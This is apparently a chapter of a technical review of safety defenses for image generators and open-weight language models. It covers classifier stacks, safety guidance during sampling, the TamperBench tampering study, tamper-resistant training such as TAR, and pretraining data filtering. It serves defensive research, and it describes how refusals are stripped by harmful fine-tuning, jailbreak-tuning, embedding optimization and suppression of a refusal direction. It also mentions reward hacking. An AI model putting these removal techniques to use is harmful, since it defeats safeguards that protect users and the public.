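Using several different classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Two classifiers that each miss 10 percent of harmful content would together miss only 1 percent if their errors were independent, but in practice the errors overlap. Young found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guard models got wrong, compared with about 140 expected if models with the same individual accuracies made independent errors. Requiring every classifier to approve also blocks more harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B each failed to allow 8 to 9 percent of harmless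 prompts, so a service that required both to approve could turn away up to 17 percent.

Classifiers that look at different things probably overlap less. For example, some prompts produce unsafe images only with certain seeds, as *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) also notes. An output filter can catch those images, but no prompt filter can detect the variation between seeds. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes pairing hash matching for known CSAM images with a classifier from the child-safety organization Thorn for new ones.

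Users can't inspect or remove private checks that run on a provider's servers. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes separate classifiers for prompts, uploaded images and finished images. OpenAI also runs an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which applies written policies that the company can change faster than it could retrain a classifier. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16 percent of its total computing for this kind of safety reasoning, which a small company might struggle to afford. Keeping checks private doesn't make them reliable, though. Xie and colleagues found that the failures they had studied in open-weight generators also occurred in several hosted image and video services.

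A model running on a user's own machine has no private server-side checks. One or more adversarially trained classifiers can still run there, but the user can delete them, however robust they are.

Many people use open-weight generators through another company's website or app, where they can't switch off the filters. That company can apply for OpenAI's CSAM classifier if it has the means to review and report what the classifier finds. A model's developer can also require filters in the licence, as Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.2, but this only works on companies that intend to comply.

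## Steering generation away from unsafe content

IRECE, the repair that overwrites part of an unfinished picture with fresh noise, is one of a family of defenses that act during generation. These defenses adjust the sampling in much the same way as a search for an erased concept, but they steer it toward safe output.

### Guidance with a term subtracted

The protective form of guidance subtracts an extra term from the ordinary formula:

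$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + \lambda_{+}(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}) - \lambda_{-}(\epsilon_{\text{unwanted}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

Without the last term, this is ordinary guidance with strength $\lambda_{+}$. It combines the network's predictions for the user's prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{with}}$, and for an empty prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{without}}$, into the noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ that the sampler uses. The last term uses a third prediction, $\epsilon_{\text{unwanted}}$, which the network makes from a description of what the picture should not contain, and $\lambda_{-}$ sets how strongly the picture moves away from that content. If a user asks for "a village square" and the unwanted description is "church", the first bracket points toward village squares and the second toward churches. Subtracting the second moves the picture away from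 churches.

Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, write the effect as a change in probabilities. Ideally, the sampler now draws each picture $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,\frac{p(c_{+}\mid x)^{\lambda_{+}}}{p(c_{-}\mid x)^{\lambda_{-}}},$$

where $c_{+}$ is the user's prompt and $c_{-}$ the unwanted description. A picture that fits the unwanted description well has a large denominator, so it becomes unlikely.

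*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version of this defense, called SLD, which subtracts the term only in those parts of the latent where the prompt is steering the picture toward the unwanted concept. It can also wait a few steps until the composition is settled before removing details. The team collected 4,703 real prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced such pictures 39 percent of the time without guidance, 18 percent with an ordinary negative prompt and 9 percent with the strongest version of SLD. Much of that 9 percent may be false alarms, because the classifiers used to judge the pictures wrongly flag harmless ones at about the same rate. Only 1.5 percent of the prompts contained toxic wording, so a filter for bad words would have missed nearly all of them.

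SLD does much worse against adversarial prompts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) retested it on three published sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. On the hardest set, the unguided model produced nudity in 96 percent of pictures, and SLD reduced this only to 88 percent. SAFREE, which removes unsafe components from the prompt's embedding, reduced it to 60 percent. Methods that edit the model's weights did no better than SAFREE, with 63 percent for ESD and 65 percent for RECE.

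One explanation is that SLD and SAFREE use a single fixed description of the unwanted content to decide what to avoid, how to correct it and when to stop, even when harmful and harmless parts of the picture are entangled. *Decoupled Safety Control* adds a controller that examines the unfinished picture at each step and chooses between a full correction, a milder one that protects the rest of the picture, and no further correction. The controller cut the rate on the hardest set to about 17 percent for both methods. With SAFREE, an image took roughly five seconds to generate, and the controller added 0.16 seconds.

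### A safety score on the predicted picture

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, apply a safety score before the picture is finished. At a given step, their program predicts the finished picture $\hat x_0$ from the current latent and gives it to a safety function $g$, which returns a higher number for a safer picture. It then changes the prompt's embedding $c$ in the direction that raises this number:

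$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat x_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_c\, g$ shows how the score responds to a small change in each number of the embedding, and $\rho$ sets the size of the update. Sampling then continues with the new embedding. To save time, the program skips the update when the predicted picture already looks safe enough.

The safety function can be almost any differentiable score. For nudity, the score came from a nudity detector. For violence, it was CLIP's measure of how closely the picture matched a few words describing violence. To remove Van Gogh's style, the score compared how well the picture matched his name and the plain word "art". GPT-4o then attributed 30 percent of the pictures to Van Gogh, down from 100 percent, and still recognized other artists' styles nearly as often as before.

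On 95 adversarial prompts for nudity, the share of unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 92 percent to between 8 and 21 percent, depending on the settings. The same detector guided the sampling and judged the results, which favours the method, although it also did well when a different classifier judged the pictures. The violence tests avoid this problem because CLIP guided the sampling and GPT-4o judged the pictures. On 250 adversarial prompts for violence, the strongest settings reduced the unsafe share on three newer generators, from 89 to 30 percent on FLUX, from 88 to 32 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 96 to 23 percent on SDXL.

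Steering did little to degrade images generated from harmless prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 32.0 to 31.1. FID, the usual measure of image quality, compares generated images with real ones and improved from 23.2 to 22.0 (lower is better).

The main drawback is the extra computation. Generating four pictures took 24 to 51 seconds instead of 16, and memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes, because the program has to trace the score back through the whole network. Using half precision reduced these to 14 to 35 seconds and 23 gigabytes, with about the same safety. SLD needed less than 14 gigabytes and made 76 percent of the pictures safe, but it changed them more.

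Na and colleagues also tried using the score to move the latent directly, which worsened FID on harmless prompts to 26.9. They suggest that a safety score may rank pictures correctly but exaggerate the differences between them, so that direct guidance pushes the picture too far. A change to the embedding affects the picture only through what the generator has learned about matching pictures to text, so the result stays more plausible. This helps protect against reward hacking, which is as much a risk in a defender's search as in any other.

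### Negative prompts written during sampling

A fixed negative prompt must list in advance everything unwanted that might appear, and it affects the picture even when none of it does. In VL-DNP, a program by Chang, Kim and Choi, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) writes the negative prompt as the picture develops. At 10 of the 50 sampling steps, the program predicts the finished picture and shows it to the model, Qwen2.5-VL. If a steeple were taking shape in a picture that should contain no churches, the model might write "steeple", and the sampler would steer away from steeples until the next check. The model would leave the word out once the steeple had gone.

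The team used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three published sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. The table gives the percentage of unsafe pictures for each set and the CLIP score on harmless prompts, which this team reports on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Negative prompt | Strength $\lambda_{-}$ | First set | Second set | Third set | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8 | 96.0 | 69.7 | 0.312 |
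| Fixed | 7.5 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 0.313 |
| Fixed | 15 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.296 |
| Fixed | 20 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.277 |
| Written during sampling | 7.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 31.0 | 0.312 |
| Written during sampling | 15 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 9.9 | 0.311 |
| Written during sampling | 20 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 0.311 |
| Written during sampling | 25 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 0.311 |

At equal strength, the fixed prompt usually blocks more unsafe pictures. But VL-DNP can run at a much higher strength without harming ordinary pictures, presumably because the vision-language model detects little unsafe content in them. At strength 20, VL-DNP lets through far fewer unsafe pictures than the fixed prompt does at 7.5, with almost the same CLIP score.

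Chang and colleagues' own figures don't support their stronger claim that some version of VL-DNP beats every fixed setting on safety and prompt matching together. The fixed prompt at strength 15 blocked more than any version of VL-DNP on all three sets, though its CLIP score was about 5 percent lower. That trade-off might suit a children's app. The evidence on quality is also thin, since the team measured it on only 100 harmless prompts, whereas Na and colleagues used 3,000.

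VL-DNP took 29.7 seconds per picture, compared with 12 with a fixed negative prompt and 8 with no protection. A smaller vision-language model or fewer checks would reduce the time, but the team has not yet tested either.

### Harm categories whose corrections conflict

SLD's standard description of unwanted content is a single list of 20 terms covering seven categories, such as hate, violence and sexual content. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that a longer list can give less protection than a shorter one. They ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different parts of the list, using 500 prompts for sexual content and 500 for violence. The table shows the percentage of harmful pictures.

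| Correction applied | Prompts for sexual content | Prompts for violence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

The correction for hate made sexual content slightly more common. The correction for sexual content almost eliminated it when used alone, but applying all seven corrections together left sexual content in nearly half the pictures.

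Each correction is a direction in the space of latents, and the directions differ. Suppose the corrections for churches and airplanes are arrows of equal length with an angle $\theta$ between them. If the program averages them, the push away from churches shrinks to

$$\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}$$

of its original size. At 120 degrees, only a quarter remains. The team found that the directions for different categories often diverge or even oppose each other, and that the angles change during sampling.

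Their remedy is to apply one correction at a time. At each step, the program computes the direction in which the prompt is moving the picture, $g_p = \epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}$, and a corresponding direction $g_i$ for each harm category. It then compares them:

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g_p}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

SLD corrects only for the category with the highest value, which is the one the picture is moving toward most directly. That category can change at the next step.

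On four collections of unsafe prompts, the unguided model produced harmful pictures 28 to 58 percent of the time. SLD with the full list reduced this to 7 to 25 percent, and the adaptive version reduced it to 4 to 10 percent. The adaptive version's CLIP score on harmless prompts was 29.4, about the same as ordinary SLD's but two points below the unguided model's. Choosing the category once, at the start, worked less reliably. When GPT-4o read each prompt and chose the category, the rate of harmful pictures fell by half on one collection and rose on another.

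In the supplement to *When Safety Collides*, the adaptive version took 10.3 seconds per picture, compared with 4.0 for ordinary SLD, because the network has to make a separate prediction for each category. A version for SAFREE added less than a tenth of a second but achieved less, lowering the rate on the hardest collection only from 41.5 to 37.5 percent.

Another result in the supplement suggests an improvement that needs less computation. When the team replaced SLD's terms with synonyms, its harmful rate on that collection fell from 25.2 to 14.8 percent, about two-thirds of the gain from the adaptive method. Some of the conflict therefore comes from how the list is worded, and an operator should try several wordings before adopting the more computationally intensive adaptive method. The conflict was also milder on Stable Diffusion 3, where the full list left 18.2 percent of the sexual-content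 prompts unprotected and the right correction alone left 7.8 percent.

### A moderation score for language models

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, apply the same idea to text. Their program has a language model answer a prompt and sends the answer to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores it from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm. If the highest score, $\Phi$, is below 0.1, the program keeps the answer. Otherwise it adjusts the prompt's embeddings to reduce $\Phi$ and has the model answer again.

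The moderation service provides no gradient, so the program estimates one by trial. It adds small random changes $U_1, \dots, U_N$ to the block of embeddings $X$, generates an answer for each, and computes

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i ,$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the changes. Changes that raised the score count toward $g$ and changes that lowered it count against, so a step in the direction of $-g$ should make the answer safer. A limit keeps the embeddings close to the originals. In every case, the nearest actual words were still those the user had typed.

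The test used 2,000 adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark and 400 direct harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table shows how many prompts led to answers that the moderation service flagged, before and after optimization. The last column gives the average optimization time per prompt on WildJailbreak.

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 12 s |
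| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 28 s |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 12 s |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 12 s |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 21 s |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because the program keeps searching until the moderation score is low, and the same moderation service is then used to judge whether the answer is harmful. An output filter that withheld every answer scoring above 0.1 would produce the same zeros, but this method still gives the user an answer. The quality of that answer is unclear because the main results measure only harm. Average moderation scores did not rise on 210 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, but those scores don't measure whether the answers were useful.

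The weaker result for Gemma, the smallest model, fits the researchers' conclusion that the method amplifies a model's safety training and cannot fully replace it. When they reversed the search to look for harmful answers, it produced none that were meaningfully harmful, which they credit to that training. The search was small and local, so this result gives little assurance that a stronger search would also fail.

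### Hosted services and downloaded weights

These methods suit a company that runs a generator for other people, because it can change a list of unwanted content or a safety score the same day. Erasing another concept means editing the model again and checking for damage. Two services can also run the same weights with different rules. Schramowski and colleagues offer SLD in four strengths because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits. Guidance can also supplement a weight-level safeguard. Na and colleagues obtained further protection by adding their method to a model that already had safety training.

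A host should still be cautious about the published success rates. Nearly all the test prompts came from existing collections, so the results show how well guidance handles known attacks, but not what a customer could find by searching for prompts against the guided system itself.

Guidance also repeats the errors of the score it follows. False alarms are harder to notice than with an output filter, since the user gets a normal-looking picture and may never learn that the software changed it. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), which applies safety guidance to text diffusion models, warns that broad or biased criteria can restrict harmless content and that someone could use guidance to suppress legitimate expression. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses SLD to disclose what it suppresses, which seems a reasonable minimum for any hosted service.

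SLD relies on the model's own knowledge of the unwanted concept, since the network has to predict $\epsilon_{\text{unwanted}}$. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such material from the training data. That advice makes sense for a host that controls the sampler, but in an open-weight release it leaves the knowledge in the weights and the protection in software that a user can replace. SLD and data filtering are compatible to some extent, because SLD reduced nudity further even on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images from the training data.

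SLD is available in Diffusers, a popular library for running image generators, but it only protects users who turn it on. Some hosts choose not to use such safeguards. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues found that the image site Lexica was generating pictures that Stable Diffusion's own safety checker would have withheld.

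## Open language models under a common tampering test

When someone runs an open-weight language model on their own computer, no host checks its answers, so the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove, but tested these methods with different data, attacks and scores, so the results are hard to compare. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine tests on 21 open-weight language models in *TamperBench*.

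### Nine tests and one score

The models come from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen are ordinary releases. The remaining five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defense.

| Kind of tampering | Number of tests | Changes the weights? | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 2 | Yes | A user who weakens the safeguards by accident |
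| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 3 | Yes | A user who removes them on purpose |
| Jailbreak-tuning | 3 | Yes | The same, with examples that imitate jailbreaks |
| Optimized embeddings | 1 | No | A user who searches over the model's input |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, and jailbreak-tuning trains the model to comply with one. The tests with harmless text are included because earlier studies found that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

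After each test, the team gave the model a set of harmful requests. A second language model rated whether the first had refused and, if not, how specific and convincing its answer was. These ratings combine into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful.

How well fine-tuning works depends on its settings, so the team tried 40 combinations for each pair of model and fine-tuning test. They kept the most harmful result among those that preserved most of the model's general ability:

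$$S(m,a) = \max_{h\,:\,U_h \,\ge\, 0.9\,U_0} S_h .$$

Here $m$ is the model, $a$ is the test and $h$ is one combination of settings. $S_h$ is the harmfulness score with those settings, $U_h$ is the tampered model's accuracy on a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, and $U_0$ is its accuracy before tampering. A model that answered 40 percent of the questions correctly before tampering could fall no lower than 36 percent. A model's worst-case score is its highest $S(m,a)$ over all nine tests.

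### Why the cap on lost ability matters

Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can also badly damage the model. It may then answer every request in confident detail but get the substance wrong, and a judge that scores answers on how specific and convincing they are can still rate it highly. When Hossain and colleagues lifted the cap, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B that had lost about 41 percentage points of accuracy on the general benchmark. Such a model would be of little help to anyone, whatever its harmfulness score. The same reward hacking occurs in searches for attractive pictures, and the cap prevents the worst of it.

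The general benchmark is a fair stand-in for other abilities. When accuracy on it fell by a tenth or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least a tenth in 79 to 89 percent of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills were unrelated to benchmark accuracy, so a model that stays within the cap may have lost much of its ability in a specialist field, or none.

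The cap is also hard to apply precisely. The team used 560 benchmark questions, which gives a model with 40 percent accuracy a margin of error of about four percentage points, as large as the loss the cap allows. Asking the same questions before and after tampering should reduce the error, but a few results near the cap could have fallen on either side of it.

### What fine-tuning did to refusals

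All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, including the five with added defenses. Jailbreak-tuning was typically the most severe kind of tampering.

The average scores differ more than the worst-case scores. The table shows the average score over the deliberate attacks, nearly all of which are fine-tuning, for models before and after post-training. Post-training is when a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse some of them. These scores come from a second, smaller judge that the team used to check the first.

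| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Post-training made the Llama models more harmful after tampering and the Qwen models less harmful. At 8 billion parameters, the base and post-trained Llama models both refused about 10 percent of harmful requests after tampering, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers because it kept the helpfulness it had learned even after losing its refusals. The post-trained Qwen 4B model refused somewhat more often than its base version and also gave poorer answers, while the post-trained 8B model was less harmful mostly because its answers were poorer.

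Answer quality also explains why the smallest models look safer than they are. The main judge's scores averaged 0.76 for the 0.6B Qwen base model and 0.84 for the 8B one. The two models refused at nearly the same rate, but the smaller one gave worse answers.

### What optimized embeddings did

Only one of the nine tests bears directly on inference-time optimization, because the other eight change the model's weights. That test adjusts the model's input embeddings to draw out harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues describe the resulting increase in harmfulness as comparatively mild for the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning usually increased harmfulness more.

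The comparison favours fine-tuning, though. Each fine-tuning score is the best of up to 40 attempts, while the team ran the embedding test with only one group of settings, taken from earlier research, because each embedding run needed seven to eight times as much computation. The best of many attempts will tend to beat a single one even when the two methods are equally strong, so the embedding test might have done better with more settings.

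The worst-case scores don't show what a person could do with the downloaded model without retraining it, because each is a maximum over nine tests and fine-tuning alone could have produced it. A score above 0.74 therefore shows only that someone willing to retrain the model can remove its refusals.

There is little other evidence on that point, and the results depend on how the tester searches. The small, local search by Saglam and Kalogerias produced no meaningfully harmful answers. But *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models and found that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle when the tester changed only prompts or internal states. It recommends testing prompts, internal states and weights before release. That seems right, since a safeguard that holds at one of these levels may fail at another. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with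 Model Tampering Attacks* examines whether evaluators could use tampering tests to estimate a model's vulnerability to unforeseen inputs. If they could, tampering tests might partly replace input tests, but TamperBench was not designed to establish that.

### How the added defenses work

Four of the five defended models rely on changes to how the model represents or processes harmful requests internally.

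Circuit breakers interrupt a harmful answer as it forms. Training pushes the model's internal states for harmful requests away from the states the original model had. If $u$ is an original state and $v$ the new one, the aim is

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} \approx 0,$$

which means that the two point in unrelated directions and the rest of the network no longer receives the signal it needs to continue. A later variant, contrastive representation learning (CRL), also gathers the states for different harmful requests close together, so that the model can't tell them apart well enough to give a detailed answer to any of them.

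Latent adversarial training alters the model's internal states in ways chosen to push it toward harmful behavior, and trains it to behave safely anyway. It alternates between attack and repair in much the same way as Receler, the erasure method that trains against adversarial embeddings.

Refusal-ablation training (ReFAT) addresses a more specific weakness. Many language models depend heavily on one identifiable direction in their internal states to refuse requests, and a tamperer who suppresses that direction can stop the model from refusing. ReFAT simulates this suppression during training so that the model learns to refuse without relying on that direction.

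The fifth, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), is the one aimed squarely at fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each step of further training, they simulate several attackers who fine-tune a copy of the model, look at how safe the attacked copies are, and adjust the original so that future copies will be safer. The goal is

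$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ for an average over attacks. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is high when the attacked copy is unsafe. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is high when the model loses general ability or when its internal states on harmless text drift from what they were, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance.

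How well the safeguard holds depends heavily on how the first term measures safety. An earlier approach tried to maximize the attacker's training error, but the model learned to disrupt the attack for only a few steps before the attack recovered. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain about its next word, which held back the simulated attacker for its whole run.

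### Where the defenses helped

TAR made the clearest difference in TamperBench. It lowered the average score over the deliberate attacks to 0.41, from 0.76 for the undefended Llama model. After tampering, the TAR model still refused 38 percent of harmful requests, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. CRL lowered the average score only to 0.70. Apart from TAR, the defended models refused about as rarely as the undefended one.

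TAR's advantage came with a large loss of general ability. Before any tampering, the defended model answered 18 percent of the general benchmark correctly, while the other four scored at least 40 percent. In about a fifth of its responses, it gave the text of an answer without the letter the question asked for. A more lenient grader raised its score to 24 percent, so most of the loss was real. The cap on lost ability is measured from this reduced level, so a tampered TAR model could pass with a score of about 16 percent. Some of its apparent safety may come from being a weaker model, as with image generators that resist probes partly because they draw everything worse. However, the higher refusal rate suggests that the defense also contributed.

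Tamirisa and colleagues had found a similar pattern. On requests that the model should refuse, attacks after fine-tuning succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against TAR, modestly less than the 72.5 percent against the ordinary model. They succeeded 84.8 percent of the time against circuit breakers, so after fine-tuning that defense was worse than having none.

TAR did much better at keeping removed knowledge from returning. On multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, average accuracy after tampering was 35.2 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the undefended model and 25 percent for guessing. On similar questions about chemistry and cybersecurity, average accuracy stayed within four points of guessing. General knowledge scores fell by an average of 10.6 points across the three versions of the model. TamperBench doesn't contradict these results because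 it measures refusals, where TAR is weaker.

Fine-tuning is also not an entirely fair test of every defense. CRL, for example, is meant to withstand adversarial prompts and embeddings. When Hossain and colleagues rebuilt CRL and ran a prompt search against another Llama model, the search succeeded 5 percent of the time with the defense and 15 percent without it.

### Why developers and outsiders get different results

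Casper and colleagues note that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) gave a lower figure of "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best".

Examples and steps are different units, since each step usually processes a batch of examples. With 20 examples per batch, 10,000 examples would make only 500 steps. TamperBench restates both figures as steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original comparison supports. Some of the gap is still real, because outsiders have repeated the developers' tests and obtained worse results.

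Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for TAR and RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's internal states for harmful requests toward random noise. The developers of RepNoise had reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and data but ran the fine-tuning five times with different random seeds. The outcomes included the reported result but also, in two of the conditions they tried, a model almost exactly as harmful as one with no defense.

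TAR failed in the same way when they tested its protection of removed knowledge. The version of the paper they examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but the current version claims hundreds.

Testing with a single random seed can mislead here, as it does with erased image concepts. If each run of an attack has a one-in-three chance of breaking a defense, a developer who runs it once will probably see the defense hold. An attacker who runs it five times has about an 87 percent chance of breaking the defense at least once, and can keep the run that worked. Qi and colleagues also found that results could change sharply with a different implementation of the same fine-tuning, small changes to its settings, or a different format for the test questions.

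A developer's tests also tend to shape the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues used up to 26 attackers, far more than most, and added some of them after discovering attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR. This is sensible engineering, but it means the final version was partly selected to pass the final tests. They report that it held up less consistently against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those it had trained on.

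Developers' tests sometimes miss how much a defense reduces a model's general ability. T-Vaccine trains a model to stay safe while its internal states are disturbed, but its developers measured useful ability only after fine-tuning the model for a new task. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt the defense, tested the model before any such fine-tuning, and found that accuracy on the general benchmark had dropped from about 40 percent to 8 percent. They found no evidence that another defense, RSN-Tune, had any benefit, either when they rebuilt it or when they ran the original code.

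Qi and colleagues suggest that developers claim less and say exactly what they tested. They compare this to safe ratings, one of which certifies that an expert with a limited set of common tools will need more than 15 minutes to get in. A defense for an open-weight model could carry a similar rating, but it would have to be measured in money or effort to be useful. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether having to find suitable training data would slow an attacker down much.

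For most released models, the developer has published no tampering results. When they wrote, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public evidence that developers comprehensively evaluate their open-weight models with safeguards removed.

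### Small models, and refusals only

All 21 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* presents them as leading models, which is true of their families but not their sizes, since gpt-oss-120b is about 15 times as large as the biggest of them. The team's runs on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters are preliminary. Larger models may be a greater concern, because *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the difference in harmful compliance between models with and without safeguards often grows with size.

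The evidence on defenses is narrower still, because all five defended models began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The results therefore don't show whether a defense would work better or worse on another model family. The scores are also not an upper limit on harm. In a separate trial on one Llama model, fine-tuning on a larger set of examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to 0.7, with a similar loss of ability.

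The benchmark also measures only one kind of safeguard, refusal. If a developer had kept dangerous material out of a model's training data, the model might stop refusing entirely and still be unable to give useful answers about that material. TamperBench's software can test such models, but Hossain and colleagues did not focus on them.

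## Filtering harmful data before training

Unlike refusal training, filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning hazardous material at all. If $s(a)$ measures how useful the output for an input $a$ would be to someone with harmful aims, a search over inputs tries to find

$$\max_a s(a).$$

Refusal training and most concept erasure lower $s$ for the inputs people normally type, but may barely change its maximum. Filtering aims to lower that maximum. A model trained on nothing about a particular church can't describe its floor plan, however the question is worded. This protection fails if the filter misses enough material for the model to learn from, or if the input contains the missing information.

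### A filter for hazardous science text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text with most of the material on a hazardous area of science removed. The models had the same design and amount of training, so differences in their knowledge should come from the filtering.

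The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which the team had a large language model extract from about 15,000 papers on the hazardous subject. Documents that contain fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, and more than 91 percent of web documents fell into this group. A small classifier then determines which of the remaining documents to remove. Because the classifier processes so few documents, building and running the whole filter took only 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model.

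A developer can also skip the classifier and remove every document the list flags. In one test, the list flagged 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The team's strong filter used the list alone throughout training, while their weaker filter added the classifier in the second, much shorter phase. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25 percent on the hazardous subject.

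| Training data | Hazardous subject, multiple choice | Hazardous subject, each answer scored separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

When the models couldn't compare the options, filtering reduced their scores to about the level of guessing. The multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points higher, perhaps because some answers can be guessed from the wording of the options. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even the unfiltered model didn't know the subject very well, so these results are weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much more knowledgeable model.

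### Searching over a filtered model's inputs

O'Brien and colleagues also tested their models against inference-time optimization, which few other studies of filtering have done. In separate tests, they searched for prompt text that would draw out correct answers and changed the model's internal states. In a third, simpler test, they put sample questions and answers in the prompt.

On average, the filtered models withstood the prompt search better than models with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal states as a harmful answer forms, but circuit breakers did better against the sample questions. Attacking the models by changing their internal states worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to judge each answer separately. The team optimized these changes on one set of questions and tested them on others, so the search couldn't just supply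 the answers. The team suspects that the search improved the models' guessing rather than their recall of hidden facts.

This is the best direct evidence that filtering protects against search, though it comes from one model design and one subject. The team acknowledges that a stronger search might find more. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it more resistant to both the sample questions and the changes to internal states.

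### Relearning the missing material

Resistance to fine-tuning is a separate question because fine-tuning can add knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the main training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Filtering therefore also makes people less likely to weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it for harmless purposes.

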